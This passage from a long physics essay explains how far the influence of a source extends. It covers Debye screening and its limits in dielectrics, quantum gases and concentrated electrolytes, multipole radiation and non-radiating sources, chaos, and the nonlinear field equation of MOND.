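| 0.5 | −0.042q |
| 1 | −0.175q |
| 2 | −0.81q |
| 5 | −13.8q |

The effective charge is negative because sinh(κa)/(κa) is greater than one. For a shell one Debye length in radius, the potential at r = 5a is about 0.1 per cent of what the central charge alone would produce in pure water.

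For a small source of any shape, the effective charge, averaged over all directions, is

Q + (κ²/6) Σ qᵢsᵢ² + …

where Q is the total. In a vacuum, the sum Σ qᵢsᵢ² has no effect on the outside potential. In salt water it affects the l = 0 part of the potential, and that part fades no faster than any other. For the charge and shell, Q is zero and Σ qᵢsᵢ² is −qa², so the effective charge starts at −q(κa)²/6.

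This requires ions between the charges. If the shell kept ions out, the potential inside would obey the ordinary Poisson equation, the field at the shell's outer surface would be zero by Gauss's law, and nothing would disturb the ions outside. The source would be silent again. Keeping ions out also changes the field of a source that does have a total charge. Debye and Hückel found that a charge q at the centre of a ball of radius a that excludes ions has the effective charge

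q e^(κa)/(1 + κa)

because the cloud can't begin until the ball's surface. At κa = 1 this is 1.36q. A distant observer who doesn't know the radius therefore can't determine q from the strength of the tail.

Filling the source with ions does not remove the ambiguity between sources either. In a vacuum, the silent sources are the densities ∇²χ, where χ is smooth and vanishes outside the source's region. In the linear Debye medium, they are ∇²χ − κ²χ, with the same functions χ. For example, a charge of 1.175q at the centre of a shell of radius a and charge −q produces no field outside the shell in salt water if κa = 1. In a vacuum, an observer would measure a total charge of 0.175q.

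## Where is screening incomplete?

Chemists often treat the forces between parts of neutral matter as short-range, and they usually justify this by Debye screening. This screening requires charges of both signs that are free to move, so it does not occur in glass, which has no free charges, or for gravity, because all masses have the same sign. The proofs also assume that the particles are sparse and obey classical mechanics, so they do not cover electrons, which are not classical, or concentrated salt solutions, where the ions are crowded. Physicists disagree about how far the influence of a charge reaches in these solutions.

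### Charges tied in pairs

In glass, oil or a gas of polar molecules, every charge stays close to an opposite charge. If we put a positive charge q in such a material, the molecules turn or stretch so that their negative ends face it. A molecule wholly inside a sphere around q adds nothing to the enclosed charge. Only molecules that straddle the sphere reduce the enclosed charge, because slightly more of their negative ends than their positive ends lie inside.

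An ion's energy depends on the potential φ, but a dipole's energy depends only on the field, the slope of φ. In a weak field E, thermal motion leaves a molecule of dipole moment d with an average moment of d²E/(3kT) along the field. With n molecules per unit volume, the moment per unit volume is P = nd²E/(3kT), and the molecules contribute a charge density −∇·P. Gauss's law in Gaussian units then gives

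∇·E = 4π(ρ − ∇·P)

ε∇·E = 4πρ, with ε = 1 + 4πnd²/(3kT)

Here ε is the dielectric constant and ρ is the density of the inserted charge. Mobile ions add a term κ²φ to Poisson's equation, whereas dipoles only divide the source term by ε. Outside the source the potential still obeys Laplace's equation, so the potential of a charge is q/(εr), and the potentials of the higher moments fall off with the same powers of r as in a vacuum.

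In water, where ε is about 80, a sphere around q encloses a net charge of q/80 at any radius beyond a few molecules, if we ignore water's own ions. An observer in the water with an instrument 80 times as sensitive can therefore detect q as well as in a vacuum. The water's outer surface carries the other 79q/80, so an observer outside measures the flux of the whole charge.

This calculation uses an average field, as Debye and Hückel's did, but dipoles fail to screen even without that approximation. Brydges and Martin present a short proof by Fröhlich and Spencer that covers dipoles at every temperature and activity. It shows that the effective potential between two tiny test charges among dipoles has an infinite integral over all space, so it cannot decay exponentially. The proof also shows that the dielectric constant, if there is one, is at most the value in the formula above, with the activity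 in place of n. The model smooths out the force between dipoles that nearly touch, but Brydges and Martin expect dense dipoles with hard cores to crystallise.

The Clausius–Mossotti law, a standard formula for the dielectric constant, conflicts with this limit. For example, if activity and density are equal and 4πnd²/(3kT) is 0.5, the limit is 1.5 but the law gives 1.6. Brydges and Martin attribute the conflict to how the law's derivation treats the dipoles nearest the test charge.

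Even without a test charge, an insulator made of dipoles behaves like a system with long-range forces. The interaction energy of two dipoles falls as 1/r³, while the number of dipoles in a thin shell grows as r². Each doubling of the distance therefore adds as much interaction as the last, unless contributions from different directions cancel. *Infinite Volume Limit for Correlation functions in the Dipole Gas* (2013) explains that this rules out the usual expansion for dilute gases. It instead uses the renormalization group, which averages over larger and larger scales, to prove that the correlations between dipoles converge as the container grows. *Infinite volume limit for the dipole gas* (2008) had proved the same for the pressure of a dilute gas of dipoles on a lattice.

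The shape of the container can still matter. If all the molecules in it point the same way, with polarization P, their field at the centre is −4πP/3 for a ball, zero for a long needle parallel to P, and −4πP for a thin plate perpendicular to P. These values do not depend on the container's size, so the shape of its surface affects the field at the centre however far away the surface is.

Adding free classical charges to the dipoles restores exponential screening. Pure water always contains some free charges because about 10⁻⁷ moles of its molecules per litre split into ions, which gives a Debye length of about one micrometre. Over a few nanometres, pure water only weakens the field of a charge, but by the one-millionth standard used for salt water, it hides the charge beyond about 14 micrometres.

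### Quantum loops

Quantum mechanics spreads a particle of mass m over roughly its thermal wavelength,

λ = ħ/√(mkT)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At room temperature λ is 1.7 nm for an electron and 0.008 nm for a sodium ion. Brydges and Martin trace the effect on screening with Feynman's path method, which replaces each quantum particle by a classical loop of about this size. Each point on the loop belongs to one moment of a fictitious cycle. The quantum gas then behaves like a classical gas of charged loops, with one difference. In two loops of charged wire, every point of one would interact with every point of the other. In the quantum gas, a point interacts only with the point of the other loop that belongs to the same moment.

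Let W be the quantum interaction of two loops minus the interaction of two such wires. In a multipole expansion, the terms for the total charges are the same in both interactions, so they cancel. The terms that involve the shape of only one loop also cancel, because both interactions average that shape over the whole cycle. The leading term of W is therefore a product of the two loops' dipoles, which falls as 1/r³.

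In Brydges and Martin's simplest model, two quantum charges sit in a gas of classical ions. The ions respond only to each loop's average over the cycle, so their clouds screen the loops as they would screen wires, and W remains unscreened. The probability of finding the two charges a distance r apart contains the factor

e^(−W/kT) = 1 − W/kT + W²/(2k²T²) − …

The loops are equally likely to point in any direction. Averaged over their shapes, the term in W therefore involves only ∇²(1/r), which is zero away from the origin, and it leaves no power-law tail. The term in W² can't average to zero because W² is never negative. It makes the two charges more likely to be a distance r apart, by a fraction B/r⁶, than if they were independent. For two particles a and b with one proton charge each, of either sign, B at high temperature is

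B ≈ λ_a² λ_b² l² / 240, with l = e²/(kT)

where e is the proton's charge. The tail corresponds to an attraction, even between charges of the same sign.

Neutral atoms also attract each other with an energy that falls as 1/r⁶, the van der Waals attraction. Textbooks attribute it to the atoms' fluctuating dipoles and calculate it for two intact atoms in empty space. To connect the two results, Brydges and Martin put two electrons and two heavy protons in the classical gas. The correlation between the two electron–proton pairs again falls as 1/r⁶. In a hot gas, where the pairs break up, its coefficient is the one for separate charges. At low temperature and density, it approaches the textbook value for two hydrogen atoms, and it varies continuously in between. Alastuey (2010), in *Quantum Coulomb systems*, reviews exact results for a quantum gas of protons and electrons, in which free charges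 weaken the van der Waals attraction.

The total charge is still screened, and this makes some correlations fall off faster with distance. The correlation between two particles falls as 1/r⁶. If we replace one particle with the charge density, which includes its cloud, the leading term cancels and the correlation falls as 1/r⁸. If we replace both, it falls as 1/r¹⁰.

The quantum tail overtakes Debye's exponential only at large distances. Brydges and Martin put the crossover at about 60 Debye lengths for sodium chloride at room temperature, where e^(−κr) is about 10⁻²⁶, and at about 40 for white dwarf matter. By a cruder estimate, though, the crossover for electrons in a metal is at about one screening length, so the exponential law may be less reliable there. These results come from series expansions. In 1998, Brydges and Martin still listed as an open problem proving that quantum gases lack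 exponential screening.

Neutral atoms therefore act on each other at every distance, but so weakly that the total effect of distant matter is small. The van der Waals energy between one atom and all the matter beyond a distance R is proportional to 1/R³. In this weaker sense the forces in neutral matter are short-ranged, although they have no definite cutoff length.

### Why nothing hides a mass

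Mobile masses gather round a mass just as negative ions gather round a positive charge, but they add to its field. Suppose a gas contains n particles of mass m per unit volume, and ignore the field of the uniform gas itself. Boltzmann's principle gives the density near an extra mass as n e^(−mφ/kT). Where mφ is small compared with kT, Poisson's equation for gravity becomes

∇²φ = −(4πGnm²/kT) φ

In a self-gravitating gas, the κ² term in the equation for the potential has the opposite sign from Debye and Hückel's. The solutions around a point are cos(κr)/r and sin(κr)/r, with κ² = 4πGnm²/(kT), which oscillate instead of decaying exponentially. The length 1/κ gives the scale on which the gas becomes unstable. In a cold interstellar cloud with 10¹⁰ hydrogen molecules per cubic metre at 10 K, it is about 0.13 light years, and a uniform region several times wider tends to collapse.

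Because mass is never negative, no arrangement of matter can cancel the gravitational flux, and a sensitive enough instrument can detect the total mass from any distance.

Gravity is not screened, so its binding energy per kilogram grows with the size of a body. The energy that binds atoms together behaves differently. Dyson and Lenard proved that the energy of N electrons and nuclei never falls below −BN, where B does not depend on N. The energy per kilogram that binds the atoms in rock is therefore about the same in a pebble as in a mountain. The gravitational binding energy per kilogram of a uniform ball of mass M and radius R is 3GM/(5R), which for a given density grows as R². It is about 0.13 joules per kilogram for a ball of rock one kilometre across and about 37 million joules per kilogram for a uniform ball with the Earth's mass and radius.

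### The dispute over concentrated solutions

Debye and Hückel's assumptions fail in water at salt concentrations above roughly 0.1 to 0.5 molar. At a higher concentration, the Kirkwood point, layers of positive and negative charge begin to alternate around each ion, and the potential oscillates as it decays. Theories that include the size of the ions predict that the decay length then grows with concentration, but only to a few ion diameters.

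Experimenters found much longer screening lengths with the surface force balance, which measures the force between two charged surfaces, usually of mica, across a thin film of liquid. Beyond the oscillations at small gaps, the force falls exponentially as the gap widens. The groups of Jacob Israelachvili and Susan Perkin found that the decay length of this force grew with concentration above about 1 molar. The measurements fit a law in which the decay length is proportional to the concentration times the cube of the ion's diameter. For sodium chloride, the decay length reached about 3 nm.

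In *There is Nothing Anomalous about "Anomalous" Underscreening in Concentrated Electrolytes*, Baker, Elliott and colleagues (2024) give several values for lithium chloride in water at 7 molar. Debye and Hückel's formula is added here for comparison:

| Method | Decay length |
|---|---|
| Debye and Hückel's formula | 0.12 nm |
| Simulation, with one component fitted to the charge density | 0.34 nm |
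| Simulation, with many components fitted | several lengths, up to 6.2 nm |
| Measurement by fluorescence | 7.5 nm |

A Debye length of 7.5 nm would normally belong to a solution of about 0.0017 molar, over 4,000 times more dilute.

Atomic force microscopy, small-angle X-ray scattering and most simulations have not shown the long screening lengths. Skarmoutsos and Mossa simulated lithium tetrafluoroborate in the solvent ethylene carbonate at concentrations from 0.0015 to 16.5 molar. They used 7,000 to 100,000 atoms and ran each system for at least 50 nanoseconds before collecting data for another 30. The decay length of the charge correlations grew at high concentration, but only to the modest size that theory predicts. It equalled the average ion diameter, about 0.45 nm, near 7.5 molar. Statistical noise in a simulation could still hide a long tail if the tail were faint enough.

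Baker and colleagues argue that both sides are right, because the charge density around an ion is a sum of many components with different decay lengths. They fitted 48 components to their simulation of 7 molar lithium chloride. Most of the lengths were below 2 nm, but one oscillating component had a length of 6.2 nm and one non-oscillating component had a length of 3.3 nm. The simulated box was only about 5 nm wide, so the charge density extended to about 2.5 nm from an ion, a distance over which the 6.2 nm component falls by only a third. At about 2 molar, a box 8 nm wide gave essentially the same components. But the fit still extrapolates a distant tail from nearby data, which is risky for the same reason as continuing a potential from a small patch. It also doesn't reproduce the measured law, because the lengths of the non-oscillating components shrank as the concentration rose and those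 of the oscillating ones followed no clear trend.

Another explanation is that ions form clusters. If neutral clusters only removed free ions from the solution, a decay length proportional to the concentration would require the number of free ions to fall to a quarter whenever the amount of salt doubled, but adding salt should normally increase that number. Ribar, Woodward and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster Formation induced by local dielectric saturation in Restricted Primitive Model Electrolytes*, therefore suggest that the decay length reflects the size of the clusters. Water close to an ion weakens electric fields less than ordinary water does, so their simulations let the dielectric constant drop from 78.3 to 23 as two ions come into contact. Large clusters formed, and charged surfaces interacted over distances similar to the measured ones. A uniform dielectric constant of 23 did not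 produce similar clusters. Ribar and colleagues chose 23 to keep the clusters large but finite. At 21 the solution separated into a dense and a dilute phase, so the model is close to a transition, near which large clusters are expected.

*Polarisation-mediated underscreening from weakly bonded ion clusters* (Ribar, Felber and colleagues, 2026) studies loose clusters that stretch in an electric field. Such clusters act like the molecules of an insulator, raising the effective dielectric constant and with it the screening length. In the model, the screening length is shortest near 1 molar, as in the experiments, but grows less beyond that than surface-force measurements typically show. The paper's simplest formula gives about 0.34 nm at 1 molar and 0.70 nm at 4 molar for the softer of its two kinds of cluster. The model also assumes that the share of added ions that join clusters rises with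 concentration, up to 90 per cent.

The experiments may be at fault. Some microscopists find that the effect depends on their instrument's settings. Cross and colleagues found that surface-force measurements on ionic liquids (salts that are liquid without a solvent) take a long time to reach equilibrium, but these liquids are much more viscous than salt water.

In *Molecular structure breaks universality in screening behavior of electrolyte solutions* (2026), Bui, Fairchild and colleagues trained neural networks on simulations of ions near walls and in other uneven surroundings, then used the networks to calculate the decay length directly, without having to detect the faint tail. In their simplest model, charged hard spheres of equal size, the ratio of the decay length to the Debye length grows roughly as the power 1.5 of the ratio of ion size to Debye length. The measured power is about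 3. In a model of hard spheres that all carry the same sign of charge in a uniform background, the power is between 11 and 14. The solvent's polarity and the attraction between its molecules also change how the correlations decay.

Some of these models have decay lengths as long as the measured ones, but at different concentrations, and no single law fits all the models. Bui and colleagues conclude that the size of the measured lengths is not in itself anomalous, and that the puzzle is why such different liquids should follow the same law. Because their theory assumes equilibrium, they see this as support for the view that the measured liquids had not reached it, though the support is indirect because they did not model the experiments.

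If the long decay lengths are real, a concentrated solution still screens a charge, but over a much greater distance. By the standard of one millionth, an observer in 7 molar lithium chloride could no longer detect the charge beyond about 5 nm if the decay length is 0.34 nm, or beyond about 100 nm if it is 7.5 nm. The forces would be short-ranged in both cases, but the observer could not determine their range from the concentration alone.

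## When does a distant observer see more than a few moments?

An observer on Earth can learn almost nothing about the Sun from its static gravity except its mass, but can use a small telescope to see features on its surface less than a thousand kilometres across. Sunlight comes from moving charges, whose fields do not obey Laplace's equation. Far from the source, all multipole orders of a radiated field fall off with distance at the same rate, so the higher orders do not fade relative to the lower ones as they do in a static field.

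### Waves of every order

Suppose the charges in a source of radius a oscillate at one frequency and emit waves of wavelength λ, and let k = 2π/λ. Outside the source, each component of the field along fixed axes obeys

∇²U = −k²U

This is the equation for a weak potential in salt water with the opposite sign on the right. Its outgoing solutions therefore follow from the earlier ones if we replace κ by −ik, where i is the square root of −1:

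l = 0: e^(ikr)/r

l = 1: (e^(ikr)/r) (1 + i/(kr))

l = 2: (e^(ikr)/r) (1 + 3i/(kr) − 3/(kr)²)

The factor e^(ikr) makes the wave oscillate but doesn't change its amplitude. Within a small fraction of a wavelength of the source, the orders fall at different rates, as they do for charges at rest. Many wavelengths away, they all fall as 1/r. If detectors covered a sphere at a fixed density, they would measure a given order equally well at any such distance, because their number grows as r² while the square of the signal falls as 1/r².

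The size of the source, measured in wavelengths, limits how many orders get out. Miller, Kuang and Miller (2023), in *Tunneling escape of waves*, multiply the field by r, which removes the 1/r decline. The remaining function ξ obeys

−d²ξ/dρ² + (l(l + 1)/ρ²) ξ = ξ, with ρ = kr

This has the same form as Schrödinger's equation for a quantum particle of energy 1 that meets a barrier of height l(l + 1)/ρ². A quantum particle can leak through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross, which physicists call tunnelling, and the wave does the same wherever the barrier is higher than 1. It begins to travel freely at the radius

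r = √(l(l + 1)) λ/(2π)

Around the equator of a sphere of radius r, a pattern of order l goes through at most l cycles, each about 2πr/l long. Where a cycle is shorter than the wavelength, the wave fades as it moves outwards. The cycles lengthen as r increases, so eventually they are long enough for the wave to escape. The cycles of a ripple on an infinite flat surface don't lengthen with distance, so if they are shorter than the wavelength, the field keeps fading exponentially.

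A source of radius a therefore radiates freely in the orders for which l(l + 1) is less than (ka)², which means orders up to about ka. Electromagnetic waves come in two polarisations and have no order 0. Each polarisation has 2l + 1 independent waves of order l, and they add up to about (ka)². Miller and colleagues give these counts:

| Source radius in wavelengths | Highest order that radiates freely | Waves per polarisation | (ka)² |
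|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 35 | 39 |
| 5 | 30 | 960 | 987 |
| 25 | 156 | 24,648 | 24,674 |

Higher orders still escape, but weakly. When ka = 0.1, about 1 per cent of the power in an l = 1 wave tunnels out, compared with about 0.001 per cent for an l = 2 wave. The cut-off is sharper for larger sources.

For a source much smaller than the wavelength, a short list of moments is again adequate, with the ratio of size to wavelength replacing the ratio of size to distance. An atom about 0.1 nm in radius that emits light of 500 nm has ka of about 0.001. Its quadrupole radiation is typically about a million times weaker than its dipole radiation, whether the observer is a metre or a light year away. Radiated power depends on products of pairs of terms in the expansion. *Some Aspects of the Electromagnetic Multipole Expansions* shows that the pair n and m contributes in proportion to (d/λ)^(n+m),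 where d is the size of the source, so a consistent calculation keeps every pair up to the same total n + m. To learn more about a small source, an observer has to use a shorter wavelength or move to within about a wavelength of it.

### What a telescope receives

For the Sun in 500 nm light, ka is about 9 × 10¹⁵, so each polarisation has about 8 × 10³¹ independent waves. These spread over all directions, so a telescope receives a fraction equal to its mirror's area divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the telescope's distance. At the Earth's distance, a ten-centimetre mirror receives about two million independent numbers per polarisation, enough for an image with details about 900 km wide.

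A telescope with a ten-centimetre mirror can separate the light from two points on the Sun 900 km apart because the phase of light depends on distance measured in wavelengths. From one edge of the mirror to the other, the difference between the distances to the two points changes by about 600 nm, which is more than a wavelength. The corresponding change in the points' static gravitational potentials is far too small to measure.

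Features 900 km wide on the Sun correspond to a multipole order of about 2,400. The Earth is 215 solar radii from the Sun's centre, and over that distance the static potential of such a pattern weakens by a factor of about 10^5,600 relative to the potential of the total mass.

Distance still limits a telescope of fixed size, because the share of the waves it collects falls as 1/r² for every multipole order. A ten-metre mirror pointed at a Sun-like star four light years away receives about a third of one independent number, so the star looks like a point. The observer can still measure its brightness and spectrum.

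The Sun's light also comes almost entirely from a layer a few hundred kilometres thick, because the matter below is opaque. Even if that matter were transparent, the waves could not describe every part of the interior separately, since (ka)² grows with the source's surface area, not its volume. *On Landau's eigenvalue theorem and information cut-sets* (2014) treats the surface around a radiating sphere as a boundary that all the information must cross. For frequencies up to Ω and an observation time T, the number of independent values in the field grows as Ω³a²T.

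These counts give the number of separate channels, but a faint source may put little energy into each. *Universal Limit on Communication* (Bousso, 2016) gives an upper limit of order EΔt/ħ on the information a signal can convey between distant systems, where E is the signal's average energy and Δt is how long the detectors operate. The limit doesn't depend on the size of either system, and it holds even when the sender encodes the message in the signal's angular position.

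### Why some moments cannot radiate

A wave of order 0 would look the same from every direction, so its electric field could only point along the radius. By Gauss's law, the enclosed charge determines the strength of such a field, and because charge is conserved, the strength can't oscillate. A charged ball that swells and shrinks symmetrically therefore emits no electromagnetic waves, and the field outside it remains the Coulomb field.

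Sound does have a wave of order 0, because a loudspeaker can push air outwards in all directions at once. Miller and colleagues calculate that every electromagnetic wave from a source less than 0.225 wavelengths in radius has to tunnel. At 100 megahertz, in the FM radio band, that radius is about 67 cm. An antenna much smaller than this stores a lot of energy for each unit it radiates, which restricts it to a narrow band of frequencies. Small loudspeakers and microphones have no equivalent limit.

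Gravitational waves also lack order 1, the dipole. In weak fields, the moment of order 0 is the total mass, which is conserved. The dipole moment is the total mass times the position of the centre of mass, so its rate of change is the source's total momentum. If nothing outside pushes on the source, that momentum is constant and the dipole moment cannot oscillate. Moving masses also have a counterpart of the magnetic dipole, but it is proportional to their angular momentum, which is conserved too. The quadrupole is the lowest-order moment that these conservation laws allow to oscillate.

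No law fixes the dipole moment of a set of charges, because particles with different charge-to-mass ratios can move in opposite directions while their total momentum stays constant. If every particle in an isolated source had the same ratio, the source's electric dipole would be proportional to its mass dipole, and it would emit no electric dipole radiation.

A distant observer can usually learn only a few moments of a source from its gravitational waves, even when the source is violent. By Newton's law, two black holes with a combined mass of 65 Suns that orbit each other 75 times a second are about 340 km apart. The pair looks much the same after half a turn, so it emits waves at 150 hertz, with a wavelength of 2,000 km. Taking a as half the separation, 170 km, gives ka of about 0.5, so the quadrupole dominates.

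### Sources that do not radiate

Some oscillating currents emit nothing at all. Li and Wang define a non-radiating source as a current in a ball whose electric field is zero everywhere outside the ball. For a current density J, the distant field in the direction of the unit vector n depends on

∫ J(x′) e^(−ik n·x′) d³x′

or rather on the part of this integral perpendicular to n, since the distant field has no component along the line of sight. A current is non-radiating if the perpendicular part is zero for every n. At one frequency, k is fixed, so the observer obtains only a function of direction. That is too little to determine the current, just as the potential on a sphere is too little to determine a static source.

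*On the dynamic toroidal multipoles from localized electric current distributions* (2015) uses three sets of numbers to describe the part of a current that matches the emitted wavelength. Because the component along n is missing, only two of the sets affect the field outside the source.

Suppose many small loudspeakers form a thin shell of radius b that lets sound pass freely, and all of them pulse in step. Outside the shell, their combined wave is the same as that of a single loudspeaker of the same total strength at the centre, multiplied by sin(kb)/(kb), the factor that Carimalo found for oscillating potentials. At 340 hertz the wavelength is one metre, and if b is half a metre the factor is zero, so a listener outside hears nothing, however loud it is inside. At 170 hertz the factor is 0.64, and the same shell is easy to hear. The non-radiating densities for such waves are ∇²χ + k²χ,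 with the same functions χ as for silent static sources. They depend on k, so a density that is non-radiating at one frequency usually radiates at others.

Li and Wang describe measurements at several frequencies as the main way to resolve the ambiguity. Each frequency gives the integral for all directions at one value of k, and measurements at every k would give it for every vector kn. For sound, this would determine the source completely, provided its layout is the same at every frequency. Electromagnetic measurements would still miss the component along n. An observer could therefore distinguish a shell from a point, which is impossible with static measurements. At low frequencies the shell's factor is about 1 − (kb)²/6, so the observer can work out its radius from the small drop in loudness as the frequency rises.

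The mean-square radius, the sum of each charge times its squared distance from the centre, causes this drop. Every multipole moment has similar quantities that describe how its charge or current is spread with distance from the centre. According to *Electromagnetic sources beyond common multipoles* (Nemkov, Basharin and Fedotov, 2018), these quantities do not affect the static field outside the source, but most of them contribute to radiation when the source oscillates. One exception is the mean-square radius of the total charge, because electromagnetic waves have no order 0. A charge and an oppositely charged shell centred on it therefore emit no radiation at any frequency as the shell swells and shrinks.

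Nemkov and colleagues also describe a coil that radiates although its usual moments vanish. A current loop has a magnetic dipole moment. Winding the wire into a long coil and bending the coil into a ring removes the magnetic dipole and leaves a toroidal dipole, the moment of a current that circulates through the hole of the ring and back round the outside. Replacing each turn of that coil with a tiny ring-shaped coil removes the toroidal dipole too, in the limit of tight winding, but the device still radiates in the directional pattern of a dipole.

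A toroidal dipole radiates in the same pattern as an electric dipole, so the two can cancel, a combination physicists call an anapole. If the two moments are fixed, the ratio of their waves changes with frequency, so they cancel at only one frequency. Such cancellation also requires the parts of a source to emit with fixed relative phases. The atoms at a star's surface emit light with unrelated phases, so cancellation can't hide much of the surface.

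### Small differences that grow

Light lets a distant observer recover details that the static field has lost. Chaos, the rapid growth of small differences in some systems, doesn't help the observer recover details, but it can make an outcome depend on details far too faint for any instrument to detect.

For example, the physicist Michael Berry calculated that after six or seven collisions, a billiard ball's path depends on the gravity of the people standing round the table, according to Gizmodo's *The physical limit of trick shots in billiards*. In a worked example hosted by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a 100 kg friend stands ten metres from the table, and their gravity accelerates a ball by about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. If the ball rolls for one second before it hits another, the pull moves it sideways by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, less than the radius of an atom.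 This slightly changes the angle at which the ball leaves the collision, and by the next collision the error has grown by a factor of roughly the distance travelled divided by the ball's radius, or about 30. After six collisions the error is about 2.4 cm, nearly the radius of the ball, so the next collision may not happen.

In a gas, the errors grow faster. The French mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1914 that if a tiny mass far outside the solar system moved slightly, the paths of gas molecules on Earth would soon change completely. Later accounts usually move one gram of matter by one centimetre at the distance of a nearby star. An air molecule has a radius of about 0.2 nm and travels about 60 nm between collisions, so each collision multiplies an error by about 300. Moving the gram changes its pull on neighbouring molecules almost equally, and only the small difference affects how they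 collide. For molecules 60 nm apart, that difference shifts their relative position by about 10⁻¹⁰⁸ metres before the next collision. After 40 collisions, or about five nanoseconds, the error is as large as a molecule.

The same estimate works for other disturbances four light years away or farther:

| Neglected detail | Collisions before molecules miss each other |
|---|---|
| The slight flattening of a Sun-like star four light years away | 28 |
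| A gram at the same distance, moved by one centimetre | 40 |
| One electron at the edge of the observable universe | 56 |

Berry gave a figure of about 60 collisions for one electron, as does Hammett, who credits the calculation to an exercise in T. Padmanabhan's *Theoretical Astrophysics*. In ordinary air, 60 collisions take about eight nanoseconds, not the milliseconds that Gizmodo reports. Gravity travels at the speed of light, so a change in the gram's position today would affect molecules here in four years.

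An astronomer can ignore the star's flattening when predicting the Sun's path, but the flattening still affects which air molecules collide a few nanoseconds later. Anyone who claims that a summary is sufficient therefore has to specify which distant variables it is meant to predict.

These calculations treat molecules as classical spheres in known positions. In quantum mechanics, an air molecule's position is uncertain by about 0.008 nm at room temperature, and a single collision would increase that uncertainty to more than the molecule's radius. The exact paths are therefore unpredictable even without the distant mass. No one could use them to locate the mass either, because every other body in the universe also disturbs them, mostly by far more. Borel concluded that the problem can be solved only statistically. The pressure and temperature of the gas hardly depend on which molecules collide.

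Larger bodies can be chaotic too, over longer times. Saturn's moon Hyperion, a potato-shaped rock, tumbles irregularly under the pulls of Saturn and its largest moon, Titan (Berry 2001, *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*). Small errors in Hyperion's predicted motion grow by a factor of e about every 100 days, so an error of one part in a million spoils the prediction in less than four years.

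Hyperion's quantum state is far more sensitive. Berry estimates that if nothing outside disturbed the moon, quantum effects would suppress its chaotic tumbling after about 37 years, but sunlight prevents this. A visible photon has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of energy and the moon's rotation has about 2 × 10¹⁹, so one photon doesn't noticeably change the tumbling. But its impact shifts the phase of the moon's quantum state by about 10¹¹ radians, more than enough to destroy the interference that would suppress the chaos.

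Planetary orbits are chaotic on a scale of millions of years. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that errors in the predicted positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 metres after ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, the radius of the Earth's orbit, after a hundred million. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only 30 million years.

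Small neglected forces impose a similar limit. Ceres, the largest asteroid, has less than a billionth of the Sun's mass, but its pull on the planets matters over such times. Its orbit is chaotic because it passes close to other asteroids. In 2011 Laskar and his colleagues concluded that this chaos prevents precise reconstruction of the shape of the Earth's orbit more than about 60 million years ago. Better measurements of the planets would not remove the limit.

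Chaos leaves many broader features predictable. Hammett points out that no butterfly could make it snow in New York in July, but one could change the number of rainy days that month from seven to six, or move the rain from 30 July to 28 July.

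## Does the summary depend on the field being linear?

In electrostatics and Newtonian gravity, a distant observer can find the total charge or mass from the conserved flux. Outside the source, the potential obeys Laplace's equation, which makes the contributions of higher moments fall off faster with distance. Laplace's equation is linear, so the potentials of separate sources add. Some theories of gravity have a conserved flux even though their fields do not add, and for some other field equations, the flux changes with distance.

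### Doubling the mass without doubling the force

Stars in the outer parts of spiral galaxies orbit faster than Newton's law predicts from the visible matter. Most astronomers conclude that galaxies contain unseen dark matter. Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 that Newton's law fails at very small accelerations instead, an idea that physicists call MOND, for modified Newtonian dynamics. Bekenstein and Milgrom (1984), in *Does the Missing Mass Problem Signal the Breakdown of Newtonian Gravity?*, turned the idea into a field equation:

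∇·[μ(g/a₀) ∇φ] = 4πGρ

Here g = |∇φ| is the field strength, and a₀ is an acceleration of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. μ is nearly 1 where g is much larger than a₀, so the field equation reduces to Poisson's equation there, and μ is nearly g/a₀ where g is much smaller.

The left-hand side is a divergence, so adding it up over a volume leaves only a surface integral:

∮ μ(g/a₀) ∇φ · dS = 4πGM

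The flux weighted by μ(g/a₀) through any closed surface around the source still gives the total mass M. For a spherical body, the same symmetry argument as in Newtonian gravity then gives μ(g/a₀) g = GM/r², so the field outside the body is that of a point mass. Carimalo's proof that only inverse-square and linear forces allow this assumes that forces add, so it does not apply here.

In a weak field the formula becomes g²/a₀ = GM/r², so

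g = √(GMa₀) / r

Doubling the mass multiplies this field by √2, so two equal galaxies side by side would attract a distant star only 1.41 times as strongly as one of them. Bekenstein and Milgrom show that the formula holds far from any isolated body, whatever its shape. The formula also gives the constant orbital speeds that astronomers observe. For a galaxy of 10¹¹ solar masses, the speed is about 200 kilometres per second at every large radius.

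An observer who didn't know about μ would infer the wrong mass from the ordinary flux. The field falls as 1/r while the area of a sphere grows as r², so the apparent mass inside the sphere grows in proportion to its radius. At ten times the distance where the Newtonian field equals a₀, the observer would infer ten times the true mass and could attribute the excess to dark matter.

The higher moments still have an order. Far from the body, write the weak-field potential as √(GMa₀) ln r plus a small correction, and keep only terms of first order in the correction. A correction with a pattern of order l then fades as r^(−s), where 2s² = l(l + 1). Relative to the force of the total mass, each order fades as follows:

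| Order l | Newtonian gravity | Weak-field MOND |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r⁻¹ | r⁻¹ |
| 2 | r⁻² | r^(−1.73) |
| 3 | r⁻³ | r^(−2.45) |
| 4 | r⁻⁴ | r^(−3.16) |

In both theories, a suitable choice of origin removes order 1 and the quadrupole comes next, so the ordering doesn't require Laplace's equation. But for the nonlinear equation there is no formula that gives the strength of each pattern as a weighted integral over the source, because the effects of the source's parts don't add. For nearly spherical bodies, one can still treat the departure from a sphere as a small disturbance, as *On the problem of deformed spherical systems in Modified Newtonian Dynamics* (2016) does.

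In Bekenstein and Milgrom's theory, unlike in Newtonian gravity, a uniform field from distant bodies affects how the parts of a system move relative to one another, because μ depends on the total field. Suppose a small galaxy sits in a cluster's uniform field, which is weak but stronger than the galaxy's own. The galaxy's field then falls as 1/r² again, but even if the galaxy is perfectly round, its field at a given distance is √2 times as strong along the direction of the cluster's field as at right angles to it. The equation for the galaxy's field is nearly linear in this regime, so dividing distances along the cluster's field by √2 restores an ordinary multipole expansion.

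A small body in the field of a much larger one falls like a test particle, whatever its internal structure. But the acceleration of a large body depends on its own mass. If two isolated bodies have masses M and M/100 and the field is weak, the heavy one accelerates a tenth as fast as a test particle would in its place. In Newtonian gravity, the heavy body and the test particle would accelerate equally.

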